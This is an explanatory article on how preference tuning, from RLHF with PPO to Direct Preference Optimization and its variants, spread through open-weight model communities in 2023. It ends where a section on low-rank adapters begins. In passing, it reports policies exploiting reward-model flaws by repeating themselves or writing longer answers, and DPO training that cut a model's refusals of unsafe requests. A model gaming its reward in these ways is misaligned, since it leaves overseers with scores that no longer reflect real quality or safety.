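# How cheap preference tuning changed open-weight model communities and their incentives

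## Open-weight models and the cost of alignment in early 2023

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters are available for anyone to download, whether or not its makers publish the data and code behind it. These parameters are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Since early 2023, hobbyists, students and small companies have modified such models and shared the results, mostly on the Hugging Face Hub website. Preference tuning is the part of training in which a model learns to favour answers that a judge has marked as better over answers marked as worse. Large laboratories used it to turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT, and at first it required reinforcement learning, a specialised team and a lot of hardware. In the second half of 2023, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a simpler method, made preference tuning practical for individuals.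 Thousands of derivative models followed, as did public rankings in which high scores did not always reflect ability.

### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, which accounts for most of the cost. The model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters to get better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Meta released the LLaMA family of models to researchers in February 2023. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that pretraining used up to 1.4 trillion tokens of public text. The largest model, with 65 billion parameters, took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 processors, or roughly a million processor-hours.

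A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text rather than answering requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments.

Supervised fine-tuning deals with much of this. People write example answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as before, so it learns to imitate them. But someone has to write a good answer to every prompt, and the model never sees a bad answer labelled as bad.

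Preference data provides that missing information. A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. The judge only has to compare the answers, which is usually easier than writing one. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, notes in a lecture, *Life after DPO* (2024), that training on absolute quality scores did not work, but training on pairwise choices did, and those choices were easy to collect. The labels are still noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that the people who labelled OpenAI's data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

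Carrying out these later stages requires access to the weights. A customer who uses a model through a company's interface sends and receives text, and the company can filter, change or withdraw the service. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model privately, train it further, combine it with another model, compress it to fit a smaller machine (quantizing) and pass the result on. LLaMA made this practical on modest equipment. Its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size, and Touvron and colleagues ran it on a single graphics processor. Within weeks, hobbyists had got LLaMA working on phones. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that it ran at one second per token on an old Pixel 5.

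### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The established way to use preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues gave the standard account of it when they described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, then used preferences in the next steps.

For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers sampled from the model. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so each prompt gave a good deal of data. On these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a language model whose output layer gives a single number instead of a next token. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, training minimizes

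$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score. The difference between two scores then stands for the log-odds that a labeller would prefer one answer to the other. A gap of one point means a predicted 73% chance, a gap of three points about 95%.

The last step optimizes the language model, now called the policy, against that score, using an algorithm named Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It runs as a loop over prompts that need no human labels (31,000 of them for InstructGPT). The policy generates an answer and the reward model scores it. The training program then subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model, so that the quantity to maximize is

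$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the policy gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the supervised model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where high scores are unreliable.

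A further model, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in an answer. Subtracting that estimate from what actually came gives the advantage $\hat{A}$, a measure of whether the choice of tokens was better or worse than expected. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, the algorithm maximizes

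$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

which removes any gain from pushing $\rho$ further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the favoured direction. Then the policy generates new answers and the loop repeats.

Outsiders wanted the method used to train InstructGPT because of its results. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3.

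### Four models in memory

PPO in this form keeps four models loaded at once. The usual arrangement, as Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, set it out, is this:

| Model | Job during PPO | Starts as | Changes during PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates the answers; the end product | The supervised model | Yes |
| Reference | Gives the probabilities for the penalty | A copy of the supervised model | No |
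| Reward | Scores finished answers | A language model trained on preference pairs | No |
| Value | Estimates the reward to come | A copy of the reward model | Yes |

Recipes differ in their starting points. For instance, the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) initializes the reward and value models from a pretrained model.

A model in training takes far more memory than a frozen one because the optimizer stores several extra numbers for every parameter. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) budgets 18 bytes per parameter for each of the two models in training and 2 bytes for each of the two frozen ones. The total is 40 bytes per parameter, or about 280 gigabytes for models with 7 billion parameters, which is about 2.2 times what supervised fine-tuning needs. Santacroce and colleagues estimate more than three times the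 memory of supervised fine-tuning, and about 220 gigabytes in total for LLaMA 7B. They scaled up to that total because they judged the full run too expensive to carry out. The two totals rest on different assumptions, but either would require three or four 80-gigabyte A100 cards for the smallest LLaMA, while a hobbyist might own one consumer card with a fraction of that memory.

Santacroce and colleagues also published a way around the memory problem in September 2023. They used adapters, small sets of added weights that train while the original model stays fixed, to run PPO on LLaMA 7B in 68 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single A100. Training then took nearly 19 seconds per sample, most of it spent generating answers.

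### Why small teams failed to reproduce it

Hardware was probably the lesser obstacle. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage took 60 petaflop/s-days, about twelve times the supervised stage but under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Smaller experiments needed even less. In *AlpacaFarm*, a Stanford test bed for methods that learn from feedback, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that most of the methods they tried, including PPO, trained in under two hours on one machine with eight A100s. They paid $3,000 for ten thousand human preference labels, an amount a university group could afford.

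Such a group could not easily get a working recipe for RLHF. In July 2023, Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University complained in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that there were no open implementations to study. They described a method so sensitive to its settings that the cost of trial and error kept researchers from attempting it. Four models have to work together, and a poor reward model can misdirect the training.

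*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, a 2023 paper on PPO's side effects, describes training runs in which the model suddenly stopped answering or broke off mid-sentence and never recovered. A batch size of 128 was too small for stability, and 2,048 was too large. To work around this, once the researchers had found good settings, they ran everything three times from different random seeds and kept the best run.

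Other failures looked like success because a policy can exploit flaws in the reward model and collect high scores for bad answers. Santacroce and colleagues saw this with data from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The most upvoted answers tended to be longer, which led to trivial reward models, and the policies often learned to repeat themselves. Dubois and colleagues saw a slower version, in which further optimization first improved the answers, according to human judges, and then made them worse while the reward kept rising. Detecting this decline requires judging answers at several points during training, and each human evaluation of one model cost Dubois and colleagues $242.

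Results also depended on coding details that papers left out. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, March 2024) lists more than twenty. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, has to be disabled because it gives the same answer a different probability on each pass, making the penalty for drifting from the original model unreliable. If the code uses the same marker for the end of an answer and for blank padding, training ignores that marker, and the model often runs on without stopping. The paper was also the first to openly reproduce how OpenAI's 2020 results on summarizing Reddit posts improved with model size. Huang's team chose summarization because it is far easier to evaluate than general instruction following.

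The same method could look like good value to a large laboratory such as Meta, which had staff who could cope with failed runs. Lambert quotes Meta's paper on Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, which acknowledges reinforcement learning's reputation for instability but praises its "cost and time effectiveness".

### The chat models of spring 2023

Outsiders therefore turned to imitation, which they could do reliably. On 13 March 2023, a Stanford group released Alpaca (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They started from 175 instructions and answers written by people, and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate similar ones until they had 52,000. The data cost less than $500. Supervised fine-tuning of LLaMA 7B on it took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89.

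That comparison was small, and the people judging it had built one of the models. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that it might be limited in scale and diversity, and they found that Alpaca made things up even more often than the model it was trained to imitate. They soon took the public demo offline, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Even so, the important result was how little Alpaca cost to build, and anyone could repeat the process.

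Students and academics at Berkeley and four other universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. They trained it on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a site called ShareGPT. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), training cost about $140 for the 7-billion-parameter version and $300 for the 13-billion-parameter version, partly because the team used discounted cloud machines that the provider could reclaim at any time. The team claimed that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on GPT-4's scores for answers to 80 questions, a method they called "fun and non-scientific".

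Koala, another Berkeley model, came out on 3 April. Its training data included Alpaca's data, ShareGPT conversations and Anthropic's public set of human preferences. Nine days later Databricks released Dolly, which was trained on 15,000 examples written by people. In mid-April the OpenAssistant project published 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 volunteers, so by then even human judgements were available for free.

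Nearly all of these models were trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Lambert describes StableVicuna, released at the end of April, as the first open model trained with standard RLHF, including PPO, and calls it ahead of its time.

The legal basis for this work was weak. LLaMA's licence prohibited commercial use, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models. Lambert calls the ShareGPT data a legal grey area because most ShareGPT datasets had neither a licence nor the users' consent. Several teams published only the difference between their weights and LLaMA's, which is useless without the original weights.

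### The Hugging Face Hub

People shared most of these files on the Hub, a site run by the company Hugging Face. It hosts models, datasets and small demonstration apps, each in a repository built on Git, a version-control system for code, which records the history of every upload. Anyone with an account can publish a variant on the same site as the original.

A repository usually has a model card, a public page meant to document a model's origin, training, uses and limits. The uploader decides how much to include. Koala's card on the Hub is a few lines long. It identifies the files as a difference from LLaMA, links to the code and a demo, and limits use to academic research under the terms of both Meta and OpenAI.

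The Hub also shows how often people download each model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts only requests for certain files, because one repository may hold many files or the same weights in several formats. The site counts these requests on its own servers and collects no extra information from users. A high count shows that a model is in demand, but not necessarily that it is good.

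### Mid-2023

By early summer, an amateur could get a capable base model, free instruction data, working code for supervised fine-tuning and a place to publish for a few hundred dollars. But more imitation was bringing little further improvement. When Dubois and colleagues had people compare LLaMA 7B with text-davinci-003, the base model won 7% of the time. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised that to 44%, while a version trained on 52,000 examples did slightly worse, at 41%. PPO on human preferences raised the 10,000-example version to 55%. Some of that gain may be due to length, since PPO more than doubled the length of the answers and the judges liked longer ones. Still, it was the largest improvement available after the supervised stage, and hardly anyone outside the laboratories could get it reliably.

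The paper that introduced DPO appeared on 29 May 2023. In *Lecture 6* of a later course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were still struggling at the time to get open versions of the RLHF pipeline running, and that most models described as aligned had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. DPO needed neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop, but people did not find the data and settings that made it work until about the autumn.

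## How Direct Preference Optimization works and where it fails

DPO starts from the same kind of preference pairs as RLHF with PPO and in theory aims for the same final model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model's own probabilities can replace the reward model.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation begins with the goal of RLHF, in which the policy $\pi$ should earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without drifting far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

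$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the answers that the policy generates. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. As in PPO, $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized.

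PPO approaches the best policy by trial and error, but the problem also has an exact solution, which was known before DPO. To find it, flip the sign and divide by $\beta$, so that the task is to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Because $\frac{1}{\beta}r$ equals $\log \exp(\frac{1}{\beta}r)$, the reward can move into the denominator of the fraction, which becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y))$. This is the reference probability, scaled up or down according to the reward. The scaled values do not generally add up to 1 over all possible answers, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, corrects that:

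$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, not on the policy. The divergence has its minimum, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

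The optimal policy is therefore the reference model reweighted by reward. If one answer has a reward 0.5 higher than another and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds between them shift by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148. With $\beta$ at 1, the factor is about 1.6.

This formula does not help anyone generate text, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

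$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The derivation also needs the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF's reward models use to turn scores into preferences. It gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ as $\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, so only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the sum that nobody could compute. The subtraction cancels this term.

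Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Rewards that differ only in this way are interchangeable, so nothing useful is lost when the term that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, whose parameters are $\theta$. Training then looks for the parameters that make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs, that means minimizing

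$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_c) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is an answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It measures how much more or less likely the answer has become since training began, and $\beta$ times this log-ratio acts as an implicit reward. For each pair, the program computes four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model, by adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.

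### A worked example

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. DPO therefore assigns the judge's choice a probability of 0.5, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69.

After some training, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3. The chosen answer is about seven times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as likely. The margin, the expression inside $\sigma$, is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. The preference probability is $\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47.

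The gradient, which determines how the parameters change, also depends on the margin $m$. For one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_c - g_r)$$

Here $g_c$ is the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability under the policy, and $g_r$ is the same for the rejected answer. A training step moves against the gradient of the loss. It therefore pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a strength proportional to the weight $\sigma(-m)$:

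| Difference between log-ratios | Margin (β = 0.1) | Preference probability | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Preference pairs influence training most when the model ranks them wrongly, and little when it already ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

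### The first comparison with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared the two methods chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO's did in 26%.

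Another task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given amount of drift. DPO gained more reward than PPO at every level of drift, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier.

The dialogue test was weaker evidence because it lacked a strong PPO baseline. The researchers found no prompt or setting at which a public PPO model trained on the same data beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their DPO run. They instead compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling, in which a model generates 128 answers and a reward model picks one. DPO did about as well with a small fraction of the computation per answer.

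The group had barely tuned $\beta$, so DPO seemed to need almost none of the trial and error that had defeated small teams with PPO. It still needed some. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people took until the autumn to find good settings, which included surprisingly low learning rates.

### What "offline" means

DPO is simple, but its drawback is that it is offline. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs collected before training starts. The model generates no answers during training, so no judge rates its current output. PPO is online, meaning that it trains on new answers the model generates in every round.

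In the original procedure, the reference model generates both answers in each pair, so the data matches the model at least at the start of training. But Rafailov and colleagues expected most people to prefer reusing public datasets, whose answers often come from other models. For those cases, they recommended supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers first, to reduce the mismatch.

The mismatch still grows during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the policy eventually generates text quite unlike the training pairs, while the loss is still computed on those pairs. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an answer that never appears in the dataset provides no preference signal. Its probability can still change because every answer depends on the same parameters, but that change isn't based on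 any judgement of the answer itself.

Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO but trains on new answers from the current model. At each step, the model generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a new preference pair. This brings back the reward model and slow text generation that DPO had removed from training, but not PPO's value model.

### How much offline training loses

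Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) provide the clearest measurement in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They started every run from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied how often the copy that generated answers received the latest weights. In offline DPO, that copy kept its starting weights throughout. In online DPO, it received new weights after every update, and in "semi-online" DPO, after every 5, 10 or 100 updates. They also ran GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that drops the value model and compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt.

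Separate models were trained on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and on ordinary chatbot requests, where a reward model scored the responses. Math500 measures accuracy on 500 problems. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model as judge, in this case GPT-4 for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length.

| Training | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard |
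|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the available gain in mathematics and about half in the chatbot tests. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, so most of the difference seems to come from how recently the answers were generated, not from reinforcement learning itself. The answers did not have to be very recent, since updating the generator once every 100 steps was enough in mathematics.

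Most hobbyists lacked the hardware for this improvement. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 Nvidia H200 processors for training and at least eight more to generate answers. Online training on chatbot requests alone also lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, a side effect that does not appear in the headline scores.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) found that the gap between DPO and other methods depended on the size of the model and on the test. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using the same code for every method. At 1.5 billion parameters, offline DPO scored 49.1%, supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions 54.4%, and an online relative of GRPO 58.0%. At 0.5 billion parameters, the online method scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%, and used many times as much compute. On harder competition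 problems, the five methods that Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters finished within 0.54 percentage points of one another. A plausible reason for the online method's uneven results is that a model must already solve some problems correctly before it can learn from its own successes. Li had no online runs above 1.5 billion parameters.

A much larger set of runs at Google supports the view that the data source matters more than the loss. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 methods in more than 3,500 runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, for summarization and dialogue. They gave every method the same tuning budget and ran DPO online. Online DPO finished in the top group with GRPO and REINFORCE, an old and simple reinforcement learning method, but PPO did not. The judge was another language model with an estimated accuracy of 70%, so small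 differences between the leading methods mean little.

Other comparisons have favored PPO. Lambert cites several in which reinforcement learning beat DPO, usually by a small margin, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that well-tuned PPO can still be the stronger method on difficult tasks. But people still choose offline training when generating answers is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent, a model that gathers information over many steps, for which online training would have been costly. Its developers generated several attempts at each task in advance and had a language model score them. They paired the two best attempts with the two worst and trained with DPO on about 21,000 pairs.

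### The chosen answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, which were +2 and −3 in the worked example. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.47, but the chosen answer is then only 37% as likely as before training. Chosen answers often become less likely in practice, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

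They reproduced it with just one prompt and single-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. This was harmless because the probability moved to other spellings, such as "yes". But when they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

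The main cause is the similarity between the two answers. If a model represents "No" and "Never" in nearly the same way, lowering the probability of "Never" also lowers the probability of "No". The rest of the update points along the difference between the two representations, so tokens that lie in that direction gain probability regardless of their meaning.

The consequences can be serious for safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The training loss still improved, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the problem. The researchers prevented the drop by removing the pairs whose two answers the model represented most similarly. This worked better than the common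 remedy of adding a supervised term for the chosen answers.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen answers became much less likely on held-out test data as well as on the training examples. The size of the drop varies, though. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in their online and semi-online mathematics runs, and adding a supervised term did not help. Lambert considers the practical impact of displacement poorly understood, but lists it as one possible reason online methods do better.

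### Longer answers

DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, so length affects the implicit reward. If the policy makes each token 1% more likely than the reference model does, a 200-token answer gets a log-ratio of about +2 and a 400-token answer about +4. If a dataset's chosen answers tend to be longer, the model can widen the margin by learning to write longer answers, without learning what made the chosen ones better.

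Preference data is often biased towards long answers because both people and AI judges tend to prefer them. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one remedy, R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to the loss. Online training does not remove the problem. In the chatbot runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, answers kept growing because the reward model gave longer ones higher scores, so the team chose the version of the model that scored best after a correction for length. In their mathematics runs, answers sometimes collapsed to very short ones when the reference model stayed fixed.

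### Overfitting

The DPO loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so separating a pair further always lowers the loss, even when the model already ranks the pair correctly.

If 73 out of 100 people prefer one answer to another, the margin that matches their preference is 1.0, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means a difference of 10 between the log-ratios. But most datasets record only one label for each pair, which leaves out the 27 people who disagreed. The best fit to that label is a probability of 1, which requires an infinite margin. Even a probability of 0.99 needs a log-ratio difference of 46, which shifts the odds between the answers by a factor of about $10^{20}$. The reference model, which is meant to restrain the policy, hardly does so here because the loss contains no separate penalty that grows as the policy drifts.

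A large and varied dataset limits the damage, since the updates that fit one pair conflict with those that fit others. With a few thousand pairs and several passes over them, the model can memorize individual labels, including the wrong ones. The shrinking gradient weight slows this but doesn't stop it. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in performance late in their dialogue training and asked whether it was a form of over-optimization.

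### Four variants

Researchers soon published dozens of modified losses. Four became well known, and each changes one main thing:

| Method | Change from DPO | Problem it addresses | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | A target for the margin | Overfitting | Yes |
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) | Single answers marked good or bad | The cost of collecting pairs | Yes |
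| ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) | Supervised and preference training in one stage | The cost of two stages | No |
| SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) | Average log-probability per token as the reward | Length bias and the cost of a reference model | No |

IPO replaces the logarithm with a square. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

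With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, the same as the difference in the worked example. IPO would therefore leave that difference unchanged, while DPO would keep increasing it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents this target as protection against the overfitting that occurs when the labels contain no uncertainty. It does not protect against displacement, because the difference can also reach 5 when both probabilities fall. Razin and colleagues found the same drops with IPO in their single-token experiments.

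KTO needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer, which chatbot users already give. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. KTO's loss function similarly treats good and bad answers asymmetrically, and it measures each answer against a baseline rather than against a second answer to the same prompt.

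ORPO starts directly from a base model. It adds a preference term to the usual supervised loss on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_c) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_c)}{1-p(y_c)} - \log\frac{p(y_r)}{1-p(y_r)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability for an answer, averaged per token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term. If $p$ is 0.6 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, their odds are 1.5 and 1, and the preference probability is 0.6. The supervised term directly counteracts a fall in the chosen answer's probability.

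SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, $|y|$, and requires the chosen answer to lead by at least a set amount $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

An answer no longer scores higher just for being long, and the program runs one fewer model. But the loss no longer includes a comparison with the starting model, so the developer has to limit drift from that model in other ways, such as using a low learning rate or a short training run.

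### Whether the variants are better

Researchers introduced each variant with results in its favour, but they usually tested the variants with different models, data and settings. Most of the advantages disappeared under matched conditions.

The most careful comparison is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025). They tuned each method separately, with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, mainly on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. After tuning, none of the other methods, including IPO, SimPO and ORPO, did better than DPO. ORPO needed a separate supervised stage and an added $\beta$ to perform at its best, which takes away the convenience that had distinguished it. The supervised stage could be short, though, since most methods came within 5% of their full-data score with 5 to 10% of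 the supervised data, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations.

Losses that compare the two answers with each other, as DPO does, tended to give better results than losses that raise or lower each answer's probability independently.

Li compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, running each method five times without tuning it individually. No variant was significantly better than DPO after Li corrected for the number of comparisons. ORPO came closest, scoring 53.9% on GSM8K, against 50.5% for KTO and 49.8% for DPO. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. A data-shuffling bug weakens these statistics, because it left the repeated runs of 12 methods with identical final losses. Li fixed the bug and retrained the main methods, and their ranking did not change.

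SimPO's result may also be partly due to its settings. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Since SimPO averages over tokens, the chosen answer would have to be about 148 times as likely per token as the rejected one to reach the required lead. With the same settings, however, SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Li attributes part of this reversal to formatting, because the larger SimPO model was especially reliable at writing answers in the form the test required.

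Broader tests have not produced a winner either. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applied the variants to Mistral and Llama 3 models and scored them on the tasks in Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard. ORPO led in instruction following and mathematics when training started from base models. When training started from instruction-tuned models, DPO was strong on instruction following and IPO on mathematics. Someone who wanted a high score on a particular task could choose a variant that suited it. In the Google comparison by Spangher and colleagues, DPO and IPO were in the top group, but KTO was not.

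KTO's main attraction is that it can use feedback that DPO cannot, and this does not depend on such rankings. People who already had preference pairs had little reason to switch. Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. Li's estimates support the point about the model, since its size accounted for differences of around 50 points and the loss function for about one. Hobbyists could not do much about the size of the base model, but they could look for better preference pairs.

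## Adapters, AI-labelled data and the Zephyr recipe

DPO removed the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop, but training every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model still took more memory than a consumer graphics card had, and someone still had to judge the answers. Low-rank adapters solved most of the memory problem, and developers began using GPT-4 to judge the answers. In October 2023, a team at Hugging Face used AI-labelled data and DPO to train a chat model called Zephyr, and published the code and data others needed to repeat the work.

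### Low-rank adapters

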